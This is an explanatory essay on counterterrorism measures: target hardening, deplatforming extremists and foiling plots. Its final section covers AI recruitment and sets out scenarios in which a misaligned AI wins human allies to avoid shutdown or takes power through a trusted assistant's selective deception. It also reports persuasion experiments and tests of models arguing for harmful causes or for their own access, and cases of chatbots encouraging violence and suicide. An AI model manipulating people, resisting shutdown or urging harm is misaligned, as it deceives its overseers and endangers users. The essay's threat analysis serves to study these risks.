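Spending on site 1 lowers *p₁*, which reduces the damage if the attacker goes there, but it also makes him more likely to go to site 2. The main result is that the defender should sometimes leave a site undefended, and sometimes leave a site less secure than she could make it for free.

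Securing one site can increase the expected number of deaths, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a successful attack would kill 50 people at a museum and 200 at a stadium. Attacks succeed 20 per cent of the time at the museum and 50 per cent at the stadium, and the defender thinks the attacker has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the museum. The expected number of deaths is 0.6 × 0.2 × 50 plus 0.4 × 0.5 × 200, or 46. The museum then installs security that cuts the success rate there to 2 per cent and the chance that the attacker chooses it to 5 per cent. The expected number of deaths rises to about 95, because the attacker will almost certainly go to the stadium. If the stadium had received the same security instead, expected deaths would have fallen.

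Bier (2005), in a plain-language summary also called *Choosing What to Protect*, explains that when there are many similar sites, the chance of an attack on any one of them is tiny, but each costs just as much to protect. The best policy may then be to protect none of them. Her example is an expensive technology that makes buildings of more than 100 storeys invulnerable. If attackers are just as willing to hit a building of 99 storeys, the public gains very little. The technology is worth public money only if attackers want to hit a few famous buildings and nothing else.

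The owner of a tall building would still want the technology, since it would send the attackers to someone else's building. Bier argues that separate owners therefore tend to overspend on security. Each protects itself partly by diverting attacks to its neighbours, who respond by adding more protection of their own. A single authority responsible for all the sites would spend less in total and put the money where it reduces the overall loss.

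The analysis so far assumes that the attacker always attacks something. Bier also considers attackers who would rather not attack if no target is worth it. Hardening can then deter an attack as well as deflect it, and measures that make every attack harder, such as better intelligence, become more useful. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) also analyses a defender who can spend on intelligence or border defence, which protect every site if they succeed. Such measures don't deflect attackers from one site to another in the same country, though they may still deflect them to another country.

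In the basic model, the defender also does better by showing her defences than by hiding them, because visible protection steers attackers away from what she values most. But an airline that can put armed marshals on only a few flights should keep quiet about which ones. Some attackers, such as certain computer hackers, prefer a well-defended target for the prestige. Heavy spending on one site can also reveal that it is weak. *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (Powell, 2007) examines this dilemma.

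These results assume an attacker who sees every defence accurately and always picks the best remaining option. Real attackers know less and are more attached to particular targets and methods, so displacement will usually be smaller than the model predicts. The model is most useful as a warning against judging a defence only by what happens at the place it protects.

### What displacement does to the arithmetic

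In the earlier example of 100 attempts, hardening the target left 2 successes and halving recruitment left 5, assuming no attackers moved elsewhere. Now suppose that 40 of the 100 attackers move to an unprotected target, where 10 per cent still succeed. Those 40 achieve 4 successes, and the 60 who stay achieve 1.2 at a 2 per cent success rate, for a total of 5.2.

| Invented scenario | Expected successes |
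|---|---|
| No defence | 10 |
| Recruitment halved | 5 |
| Target hardened, all 100 stay | 2 |
| Target hardened, 40 move and 60 stay | 5.2 |
| Target hardened, 40 move, 20 give up and 40 stay | 4.8 |
| Target hardened, all 100 move | 10 |

With 40 per cent displacement, the point defence does slightly worse than halving recruitment. The two are equal when 37.5 per cent of attackers move. If 20 of the attackers who stayed had given up instead, the point defence would again do slightly better. A modest amount of displacement or deterrence can therefore change which does better, and researchers cannot yet measure either precisely enough to say whether a real point defence would do better than halving recruitment.

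Counting successes also assumes that every success does equal harm. If each success against the new target did half as much harm, the 4 successes there would count as 2, and the total would be 3.2. If each did three times as much harm, the total would be 13.2, which is worse than having no defence.

Reducing recruitment does not push attackers towards other targets, because a person who never becomes an attacker does not threaten any target. Keohane and Zeckhauser (2003), in *Ecology of Terror Defense*, compare terrorist capacity to a stock of pollutants that has built up. Reducing the stock lowers the danger everywhere. But the example assumes that prevention cuts recruitment by 50 per cent, and no evaluation has shown that any programme can achieve this. Hardening only has to do better than what prevention programmes actually achieve, which could be much less.

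### When point defence works best

Point defence is most likely to work when few targets are worth attacking. A government can guard a handful of nuclear plants or one parliament, but not every bridge and shopping street. Point defence also works better when the attacker has no good substitute. The modified rear door that ended parachute hijackings is close to the ideal case, because a hijacker who wanted to copy D. B. Cooper needed that door. Point defence is almost as effective at reducing harm when the attacker has a substitute that does much less damage.

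The defence also needs upkeep. Hijackers got round metal detectors with plastic guns and with bottles of liquid that they said was flammable. People seeking asylum in Cuba used such bottles on American domestic flights in the early 1980s, when hijackings rose again. Sandler notes that news reports of a new trick let every other attacker copy it, while the authorities have been slow to respond. A defence that works well at first may therefore do little ten years later unless someone keeps testing it and fixing the weaknesses they find.

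Finally, the defence should be at a point the attacker cannot avoid. This can partly solve the problem of having many targets to protect, since one checkpoint protects every aircraft behind it. But it must cover every route. Bier cites an American scheme to screen shipping containers at foreign ports that handled 80 per cent of the containers entering the country. An attacker who knew this could use one of the other ports. Airlines had the same problem in June 1985, when hijackers boarded a TWA flight at Athens, an airport with known security weaknesses. A checkpoint also creates a queue, which may become the next target. In December 1985, gunmen attacked passengers at check-in counters in the Rome and Vienna airports, killing 19 people.

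## What has removing recruiters and exposing plots achieved?

Guarding targets and discouraging recruits both leave the recruiter free to try again. Other measures, such as deleting his accounts, target him directly. Police who break up a plot step in later, after the plotters have committed themselves but before they make an attempt. Both approaches can succeed without changing anyone's beliefs or guarding the target.

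### Islamic State on Twitter and Telegram

In late 2014 Twitter began suspending large numbers of accounts that supported Islamic State (IS). Conway, Khawaja and colleagues studied the effect in *Disrupting Daesh* (2018). Their sample contained 57,574 tweets from 722 pro-IS accounts (about 80 per account) and 62,156 tweets from 451 accounts supporting other jihadist groups (about 138 per account), according to Dublin City University's announcement, *Research finds social media disruption impacting on Islamic State propaganda* (2017). Conway and Lakhani report in *Islamic State’s Twitter network is decimated* that Twitter quickly suspended most of the IS accounts but not those of other extremist groups.

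IS supporters tried to avoid suspension by locking their accounts, keeping Twitter's default picture and using random letters as a name, according to *Daesh, Twitter and the Social Media Ecosystem*. These tricks probably made them worse recruiters, since a stranger is unlikely to come across a locked account with a meaningless name. Macdonald, Grinnell and colleagues (2019) report that much of the group's community-building moved to other platforms, particularly the messaging service Telegram. The group's remaining Twitter accounts were mostly throwaways that linked to material elsewhere.

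The other jihadist accounts are a useful comparison because they used Twitter at the same time. But IS was also losing territory in Syria and Iraq, which may have reduced its number of active supporters regardless of what Twitter did. Tweet counts also don't measure how many people joined IS.

According to GNET (2020), a research network on extremism and technology, Telegram removed many IS channels after the Paris attacks of November 2015 but did not keep up the pressure, so IS and other groups established themselves there. Online Jihad's *Media Mujahidin on Telegram* (2019) argues that such removals barely affected the core of the jihadist network and mainly inconvenienced outside commentators, who had been following the less important channels.

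A joint operation by Telegram and Europol, the European Union's police agency, on 21 and 22 November 2019 did much more damage. Hundreds of channels linked to the Nashir News Agency, an IS propaganda outlet, disappeared, according to CTC, the terrorism research centre at the US military academy. Telegram had deleted the accounts of their operators, so dozens of channels that copied Nashir's output stopped overnight, as the BBC reported in *Europol disrupts Islamic State propaganda machine*.

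Amarasingam, Maher and Winter (2021), in *How Telegram Disruption Impacts Jihadist Platform Migration*, compared this 2019 operation with one in October 2018, using 7.8 million posts from 1,911 jihadist channels and groups. The 2018 operation had only a modest effect. After the 2019 operation, posting fell sharply and was still low when they wrote, about a year later. CREST, which funded the study and receives money from the British security agencies, reports that supporters created 105 new channels after the 2019 operation, against 12 after the earlier one, but that the new channels lasted an average of 14 days instead of 302.

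Average channel lifespan fell by 95 per cent, but this overstates the effect of the 2019 operation because the short-lived channels posted about 57 times a day and the long-lived ones fewer than five. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 800 posts per channel after 2019, about 43 per cent fewer than the 1,400 after 2018. The drop in total posting is better evidence of the operation's effect. The death of IS's leader in an American raid less than a month before the operation could also have reduced activity, but it would not explain why dozens of channels stopped on the same night.

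Supporters then tried other services, including Rocket.Chat, TamTam and Hoop Messenger. Nashir survived in reduced form, according to *The decimation of Isis on Telegram is big, but it has consequences*, an article carried by the Syrian activist group Raqqa is Being Slaughtered Silently. Newcomers had much more trouble finding IS material, but the operation did not remove IS from Telegram. A later paper from CREST still called Telegram the most important online hub for jihadists.

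### Hate organisations on Facebook

The best-controlled study of removal is *Disrupting hate* (Thomas and Wahedi, 2023), which examined six Facebook operations against hate organisations. In each, Facebook removed several hundred core members at once. The study followed a tenth of each organisation's audience, meaning people who had seen several of the removed members' posts or interacted with them in the previous month. It used daily records for 26,359 people over 44 days.

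The operations took place on different dates, depending on how quickly investigators could gather evidence. Thomas and Wahedi could therefore use the audiences of organisations that Facebook had not yet removed as a comparison group:

*effect = change in audiences after removal − change over the same days in audiences still waiting for removal*

People in the affected audiences had been seeing an average of 4.9 hateful posts a day. That fell by nearly 0.5, or about 10 per cent. The number fell even excluding the removed members' posts, so the effect went beyond the loss of those posts. People also wrote slightly less hateful content, but they wrote less of everything, and the hateful share stayed the same.

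The most engaged followers, by contrast, initially viewed and posted more hateful content than before. A longer analysis, covering 73 days and using more comparison groups of similar Facebook users, found that this backlash reversed within two months.

Both researchers worked for Meta, which owns Facebook and does not share the individual data. They also relied on Facebook's own software to identify hateful posts. The main limitation is that they could not see what people did on other platforms. Thomas and Wahedi argue that if the organisations had still been reaching their audiences elsewhere, those audiences would have kept posting hateful content on Facebook. But someone who follows an organisation to Telegram may post hateful content there instead. The eventual decline among the most engaged followers could mean that they lost interest or moved to another platform.

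### Where banned users go

Other studies did follow users across platforms. Parler, a social network popular on the American right, went offline in January 2021 after the attack on the US Capitol. *Deplatforming did not decrease Parler users’ activity on fringe social media* used panels of about 77,000 desktop and 36,000 mobile users to track what people viewed. Parler's users spent more time on other fringe sites, and their total activity on such sites did not fall significantly.

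On Gettr, another alternative network, users whom Twitter had banned were also more likely to stay than those who could still use both sites, although the two groups posted similar content. These findings come from *The systemic impact of deplatforming on social media* (Mekacher, Falkenberg and Baronchelli, 2023), which compared 15 million Gettr posts with 12 million tweets.

These results are compatible with the Facebook study. Facebook removed recruiters from an audience that mostly had other reasons to be there, such as friends and family, whereas Parler's closure removed a meeting place that its users had deliberately sought out. As with hijackers, people with a strong motive and a good substitute are the most likely to switch to it.

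A campaign to take a hate forum offline cut its activity, active users and traffic by about half, according to *How Hard Is It to Deplatform Online Hate Communities*, HackerNoon's repost of a paper. About 87 per cent of casual users left, but half the core members stayed, and some of the activity moved to Telegram. Such a takedown would cut the number of future attackers by at most 87 per cent if they were all casual users, and by at most half if they all came from the core. The reduction would be smaller if the people who left found another recruiter. Removal is therefore better at protecting people who have barely encountered a movement than at stopping those who already belong to it.

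### How plots come to light

Four American datasets show how plots are discovered once people have committed themselves to an attack. *Building on Clues* (Strom, Hollywood and colleagues, 2011) covers 86 plots against American targets from 1999 to 2009, of which the authorities foiled 68. *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), from START, a research centre at the University of Maryland, covers 121 plots. *The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,433 extremist crimes and plots of all ideologies, including non-violent ones. RAND's *About the Mass Attacks Defense Toolkit* describes 640 attacks and plots that endangered at least four people in a public place, whatever the motive.

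| Dataset | Foiled plots covered | Owed to tips from the public | Owed to informants or undercover agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | All ideologies, 1999–2009 | 29% | 18% |
| START | Jihadist, 1993–2017 | 17% | 29% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Mass-casualty plots by extremists, 1990–2021 | 43% | 25% |
| RAND | Mass attacks of any motive, 1995–2020 | Almost two-thirds | – |

The RAND figure, which comes from the Office of Justice Programs' *Protecting Against Mass Attacks*, is high partly because the dataset includes planned school shootings, which classmates and relatives often hear about. START's figure for tips is low partly because the FBI concentrated its surveillance and informants on jihadists. The figures also differ because Strom and colleagues recorded the first clue to each plot, while START recorded the main way it was foiled. If a neighbour's call leads the police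 to send in an informant, Strom and colleagues would record the call, but START may record the informant.

Routine police work also exposes plots. In 12 of the 68 foiled plots that Strom and colleagues studied, the police discovered the plot while looking into something else. Six came to light through crimes committed in preparation, such as robbery or counterfeiting, and six through unrelated matters such as traffic stops. Only three full investigations began because someone linked records from separate investigations or intelligence databases, which is the "connecting the dots" that politicians called for after September 2001.

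Dahl (2011), in *The Plots that Failed*, likewise concludes that authorities stop most plots by getting precise information about particular people, usually through local police and domestic intelligence work. Carafano, Zuckerman and McNeill (2011), in *39 Terror Plots Foiled Since 9/11*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, instead give most of the credit to the Bush administration's policies on intelligence gathering and information sharing. The two views partly overlap, because those policies also increased the number of FBI joint task forces with local police, from 35 before the 2001 attacks to more than 100 by 2005. These task forces can follow up a neighbour's tip as well as an intercepted message.

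Jensen and colleagues estimate that a tip reduces the odds of a successful violent plot by 92 per cent, counting a plot as successful if the attacker at least used a weapon. A tip would therefore reduce a 50 per cent chance of success to about 7 per cent. The figure for informants is almost the same. Neither the number of local police nor the distance to an FBI office made a significant difference. The estimates for tips and informants are probably too high, because tips that the police ignored may never become known, whereas tips that led to an arrest appear in court records.

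The same analysis suggests that recruiting is dangerous for a plot. Plotters who recruited others had 82 per cent lower odds of using a weapon, although the effect on whether they achieved their aim was smaller and not statistically significant. Plotters with more connections to other extremists did better, if anything. A trusted friend is useful to a plotter, but each new person he approaches might go to the police. If *n* people learn of a plot and each independently has a chance *r* of reporting it, then:

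*chance that someone reports the plot = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ*

If each of 20 people has a 5 per cent chance of exposing a plot, the chance that at least one does is 64 per cent. At 10 per cent each, the chance rises to 88 per cent. Friends who discuss the matter do not decide independently, so the real chance could be lower.

### The plots nobody counts

All these figures leave out plots that nobody discovered. Strom and colleagues found that authorities stopped 68 of 86 plots, or 79 per cent. If another 50 groups (an invented number) had planned an attack and given up before anyone noticed, the authorities would have stopped only half of all plots. Plots that end by themselves hurt nobody, but leaving them out makes the authorities look more effective than they are.

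Secrecy has the opposite effect. A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center notes that intelligence successes get less publicity than failures, and that several public databases leave out foiled attacks. If intelligence agencies had secretly stopped another 40 plots, the public's share in the study by Strom and colleagues would fall from 29 to 19 per cent. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that their data probably underestimate the role of intelligence.

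Some of the foiled plots might also have failed without any intervention. Strom and colleagues excluded hoaxes and cases that ended in acquittal, but a person can be convicted over a plot that would never have led to an attack. The data show that tips and informants expose many plots, but not what proportion of real attacks these methods prevent.

### Who is willing to report?

An article by RAND, excerpted by Giving Compass, describes a woman who read her grandson's plans for a school attack, with bombs under the bleachers, and called for help. But the article cites earlier research finding that people in her position are much more likely to talk to the potential attacker themselves, or to do nothing, than to report him.

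A relative may understandably hesitate to report a man she suspects of plotting an attack. She may doubt that he means it, and reporting him could ruin his life if she is wrong or send him to prison for decades if she is right. A programme that offers help instead of punishment, such as Britain's voluntary Channel programme, might make reporting him easier. But families who see Channel as a way of spying on Muslims may avoid it, and some counter-extremism programmes have reduced trust in the authorities.

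Strom and colleagues warn that ethnic, religious or ideological profiling endangers the trust that tips depend on. Jensen and colleagues also stress trust between communities and the police. Both recommendations are sensible, but both datasets cover only plots and offenders. Neither includes people who knew something and stayed silent, so they cannot be used to measure how much distrust reduces reporting. Researchers could study this by asking people in areas with different policing what they would do if a relative's behaviour worried them, then comparing the answers with the number of reports the police receive.

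Reporting is also useless if nobody acts on it. Strom and colleagues found earlier clues in 7 of the 18 plots that went ahead. In 2009 a father told American officials about his son's extremist views and possible travel to Yemen. They opened a file but did not add the son to the list used for screening, and on Christmas Day he tried to blow up an airliner. A year before the Columbine school shooting, police prepared a warrant to search one attacker's home but never carried out the search. The same failure happened in Britain, where the Southport attacker had been referred to Prevent three times.

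Persuading the public and stopping particular attacks therefore overlap, because exposing a plot often depends on ordinary people being willing to report what they see. That willingness is probably easier to build than resistance to recruitment, because a campaign to encourage reporting can succeed without reaching the few people who would attack, if it reaches just one of the people around them.

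### Entrapment, privacy and over-removal

An informant can create the plot he exposes. START could establish when the authorities discovered 114 of the jihadist plots in its data, and in 61 cases they knew as soon as the plotters had communicated their intention. They let 12 of these 61 run to the final stage. In most of the 12, undercover officers supplied dummy weapons and waited for the suspect to collect them or try to set them off. Critics call some of these cases entrapment, because the suspect might never have found a real weapon. McCauley and Moskalenko argue that many people with radical opinions never act because they lack the means. If they are right, the objection has merit, because an officer who offers a bomb removes that obstacle.

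Police can reply that a man who tries to set off what he believes is a bomb has shown far more than a radical opinion, and that his next supplier might have been genuine. Waiting for the attempt also produces the evidence needed to prosecute. The defence is good when the suspect proposed the attack and looked for a weapon, but poor when the informant suggested both. Uneven use of informants is a separate problem. Jensen and colleagues found that 42 per cent of the 316 plots foiled with informants or undercover agents involved jihadists, and under a quarter involved anti-government or white supremacist extremists. If Muslims conclude that the police are targeting them, they may be less willing to report a real plot.

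Reporting also exposes many innocent people to investigation. American authorities have followed up hundreds of thousands of tips since 2001, according to RAND, while an average of 11 people a year carried out jihadist attacks or were arrested for plotting them. Over 15 years that is about 165 people, or more than 1,000 tips per person. The true ratio is somewhat lower because some tips concerned other kinds of extremist.

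Asking for more specific reports would reduce this problem. Of the 68 foiled plots in the study by Strom and colleagues, 12 were discovered because a member of the public reported a particular plan, and only one because somebody seemed to be watching a possible target. A hotline that asks about threats and plans would probably catch most of what the public can usefully report, with far fewer calls about tourists taking photographs. The authorities would still have to investigate some harmless people, and should delete their records afterwards.

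When a company removes accounts without a court order, it decides for itself what counts as extremism. It can silence lawful speech, and the user may have no independent body to appeal to. The Facebook operations partly address this problem because investigators identified particular members of an organisation and left the much larger audience alone, which is a narrower approach than deleting every post that a program classifies as hateful. A company can also restore an account that it removed by mistake, but this doesn't fully make up for cutting a user off during an election or a protest.

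Removal can also hamper the police, because a recruiter who loses a public channel may move to a private one that the police cannot watch. The police may sometimes be right to ask a platform to leave an account open while they identify the people behind it. But waiting gives the recruiter more time to reach new people, so a delay makes sense only when the police expect to learn something specific from it.

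## How can an AI recruit people, and what has been observed?

All the recruiters that police and social media companies have tried to stop were people. An AI system might also recruit people if it were misaligned, meaning it pursued goals its developers did not intend. Experiments show that AI systems can out-argue skilled people, at least in writing. There is much less evidence that any system has used this ability for a goal of its own.

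### Why an AI system might want human allies

An AI system runs on machines that people own and can switch off. Human allies could do physical tasks that it can't, such as installing a server or collecting a parcel. They also have the legal standing it lacks, so they can open a bank account, sign a lease or start a company. Employees have access to buildings, passwords and colleagues who trust them. Supporters can also protect it politically, because a company or government will hesitate to switch off a system that many customers or voters want to keep.

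Human allies would matter most to an AI system of intermediate ability, which could influence many people but could not seize data centres or factories without someone noticing and shutting it down. A much more capable system might not need anyone's help. The size of the threat therefore depends partly on how long AI systems stay at that intermediate level, which nobody knows.

The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that such a system would not need extraordinary powers of persuasion. Lenin and Hitler took over countries with only human abilities, so an AI system could find someone with similar ambitions and help him. It could back several candidates at once and drop those who failed. The essay suggests that the most useful targets would be the heads of AI companies, because their products can talk to nearly a billion people and write software that runs almost everywhere.

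*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that persuades through trust more than eloquence. The AI is an assistant to a politician and has a long record of good advice. He once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and his state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the assistant tells him that his longtime adviser is secretly undermining him. His chief of staff, a think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents all seem to support this, but the same AI influenced or wrote most of them. The politician has no reason to check this claim more carefully than the assistant's many earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

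An assistant in this position may not have to lie much, since it can highlight some evidence and leave out the rest. An official who is suspicious and checks everything will work more slowly than rivals who trust their assistants. The essay deliberately assumes a bad case, in which developers have failed to make the system honest and different AI systems may cooperate in a deception. It claims only that an AI could convince people of slightly outlandish things, not that 1 + 1 = 3.

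The argument from trust is the better of the two. Successful dictators are a few of the many people who have tried to take power, so their success is weak evidence of the odds of any one attempt. Backing many candidates improves the chance of finding a good one, but each approach also adds to the risk that someone reports it, as it does for plotters who recruit. The trusted assistant avoids this risk because it never makes a request that looks like recruitment. The politician who dismisses his adviser has been deceived into helping, and as far as he knows there is nothing to report.

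### Would people and institutions adapt?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* grew out of a conversation with a sceptic, who compared power to an efficient market in which others notice and push back when someone finds a new way to gain influence. Unlike a computer program, which stays vulnerable until someone fixes its security flaw, people change their behaviour after a few bad experiences. They have learned to distrust emails from foreign princes, for example, although fraudsters still make money.

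Readers of the essay raised other doubts. One pointed out that skill at persuasion has probably affected human survival and reproduction for a very long time. If evolution has made people good at persuasion, AI systems may take longer to surpass them at it than at mathematics. Another argued that extreme persuasion involves much more than words. The cult leader Charles Manson, for example, controlled his followers with drugs and power games, which would be hard for a chatbot to copy. A third replied that an AI system could get round this by persuading a charismatic person to help.

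The essay on trusted assistants disputes the claim that the truth will win out, citing tobacco executives who maintained for years that smoking was safe while others tried to correct them. Rival AI systems could expose a lie only if someone had put them in a position to see it, and a politician would still have to decide which system to believe.

How well people adapt probably depends on whether they can see what is happening to them. A pushy chatbot that asks for money would soon become notorious, but a slightly biased summary might never attract attention, in which case institutions couldn't respond to it. The sceptics' case is stronger against a slow takeover than against a single well-timed deception. One reader asked what an AI system would do with its new power if it still needed people to run the economy. Another answered that it would persuade people to build robots to replace them.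 That would take years, giving governments and rival companies many chances to find out.

### Who directs the AI?

The available evidence covers three situations. Only the one in the last row of the table is AI recruitment in the strict sense, because it is the only one in which the system pursues a goal of its own.

| Who directs the AI | What it would look like | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
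| An extremist or other person | He uses a chatbot to write to possible recruits | Good experiments on persuasion and on models' willingness to attempt it, but few documented recruits |
| Nobody with a recruiting aim | A companion chatbot encourages a user's violent plans | One criminal conviction and a growing number of lawsuits |
| The AI system itself | An agent wins helpers for its own goal | A few suggestive tests, and no confirmed case outside them |

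### Can AI systems out-persuade experts?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, funded the work, and several of the researchers are based there.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a persuader, and rated it again. Software chose an AI or human persuader at random and did not tell the participant which it was. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. The researchers adjusted for people's starting opinions and then calculated:

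*persuasive effect = average agreement after a persuasive chat − average agreement after a neutral chat*

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, shifted opinions by about 13 points on average, more than any group of human persuaders did.

| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
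| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues themselves, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Those who returned for a second attempt first practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. But none of the 275 people assessed individually in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI average.

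The AI systems' main advantage was speed. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, persuasive effect was closely correlated with the number of claims, and less closely with the number of accurate claims. Participants had almost no ability to tell when a partner was making false claims.

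Participants rated the restricted version as more human-like, so an AI system that sent short messages slowly to pass as human would lose most of its persuasive advantage. It would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater and would cost much less to employ.

### From opinions to donations

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After talking to a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. A control group again had a neutral chat.

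The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person over the control group, and Claude raised them by 21.3 pence. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers, so most of the difference came from larger gifts. This is good evidence that a chatbot can get people to act, but donating here was very easy. It was legal and generous, took a few seconds, and used money the participants had just received.

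In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who answered the policy questions, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation study, people received another £1 after about four and a half months, and their earlier conversations with Claude or a canvasser no longer detectably affected how much they gave.

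The fading matters a great deal for recruitment because an ally who has to keep a secret or break the law months later needs to stay committed. A single 14-minute conversation does not seem to have much lasting effect, though its immediate effect may be enough for a recruiter who needs one quick act, such as a click or a small payment. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

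These results also don't show whether participants would take risks, since none had to give up a job, deceive a friend or face arrest. The researchers cite their own earlier findings that an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour can be unrelated, and that conversations packed with information are less effective at moving people to political action. This fits McCauley and Moskalenko's finding that most people with extremist opinions never act on them. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to a chatbot they had no history with. People who avoid such studies may be harder to persuade, and those who have confided in the same chatbot every night for a year may be easier to persuade.

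Hackenburg and colleagues mention further obstacles. Platforms can demand proof of identity, which would keep an AI system from reaching some of its target audience. Most people pay limited attention to politics, and how often they see a message can matter more than how good it is. However, labelling messages as AI-generated seems a weak safeguard, since it did not make them less persuasive in an earlier study they cite.

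### Will models argue for extremist causes?

An extremist who wants to recruit with a chatbot first has to get it to cooperate. Kowal, Timm and colleagues tested whether models would do so in *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), a study for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. They instructed one model to argue for a given statement, while a second played a user who disagreed and a third judged whether the messages were an attempt to persuade. The full paper, *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), defines an attempt as any content apparently meant to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

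The test has 600 topics in six categories, from harmless opinions about cake to kidnapping for ransom. In the first results, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a sympathetic and coercive case for joining Islamic State. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, still tried to persuade in about 30 per cent of the clearly harmful cases. When the researchers retrained GPT-4o on harmful examples, its safeguards almost disappeared.

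*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026) tested newer models and found different results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 made almost no attempts to persuade on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request, including requests to argue for mass murder, whereas the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had made attempts in 35 per cent of cases on the same harmful topics. Its behaviour also depended heavily on the reasoning setting, with attempts in about 90 per cent of harmful cases on low and about 25 per cent on high.

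The category closest to AI recruitment, arguments for undermining human control, had much weaker safeguards. It includes telling a user to give the model full access to a computer system. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 refused only 15 to 20 per cent of requests in this category and the conspiracy theory category, up from about zero in earlier models. Developers have evidently trained these two models more to avoid arguing for terrorism than to avoid arguing for their own access. Some of these requests may be fairly harmless, since a system administrator can have good reasons to grant an AI agent access.

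The scores are already dated because the companies have since released other models. They also measure how willing the models were to persuade, not whether they would succeed, because the conversations were with a simulated user. Testing a terrorist pitch on real people would be unethical. In its own tests, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro was more inclined to manipulate than earlier models but did not establish that it was more effective at it. Kowal and colleagues point out that those tests had too few data points to detect even a large improvement.

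In both sets of experiments, researchers told the models what to argue, so the results apply most directly to people who use AI as a tool. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold written conversations with the public, so extremists could presumably do the same. Public cases of extremists recruiting someone this way are much harder to find than cases of attackers asking AI for technical help. One such attacker was the soldier who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on 1 January 2025. He had already decided to attack when, according to the police, he asked ChatGPT about explosives.

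### Chail and the Replika chatbot

A chatbot can also encourage violence even when no one is using it to recruit. On Christmas Day 2021, 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he had come to kill the Queen. He wanted revenge for the Amritsar massacre of 1919, in which British-led troops killed hundreds of Indians.

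In the weeks before, Chail had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika and regarded as his girlfriend. When he wrote that he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it called this wise, and it later assured him he could do it.

Chail pleaded guilty to an offence under the Treason Act, and in October 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years. The judge considered him particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement because he was lonely, depressed and suicidal. But the judge found that he had formed homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. Chail had earlier applied for security and military jobs to get closer to the royal family.

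Chail therefore brought the cause and the plan to the chatbot himself. If the chatbot contributed, it probably did so at the commitment stage, by approving his decision when a friend might have argued with him or called the police. Replika had nothing to gain from the Queen's death, and a program designed to please its user could have produced those replies without any other goal. Nobody can say whether he would have gone to Windsor without the chatbot.

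### The Gavalas lawsuit

In a more recent American case, the cause the chatbot allegedly promoted was its own freedom. Joel Gavalas sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California on 4 March 2026, after the death of his 36-year-old son Jonathan, according to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*. The complaint concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, as the Miami Herald's *Read the lawsuit alleging Google A.I. chatbot coached Florida man to suicide* reports.

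A complaint described in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man's death by suicide and 'mass casualty' attempt* alleges that Gemini convinced Jonathan Gavalas that it was a conscious superintelligence, that they were in love, and that he had been chosen to lead a war to free it from captivity. The complaint also alleges that Gemini convinced him that his father was a foreign intelligence asset.

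According to the Associated Press (O'Brien, 2026), the lawsuit alleges that Gemini then gave him a mission to cause a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's main airport and leave no records or witnesses. The mission failed. The complaint says that Gemini afterwards urged him to take his own life, and that he did so on 2 October 2025.

Google responded that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis hotline many times. A spokesperson said Google designed it not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. Google's account and the accusation could both be true, because a chatbot can give a hotline number in one message and return to the fantasy in the next.

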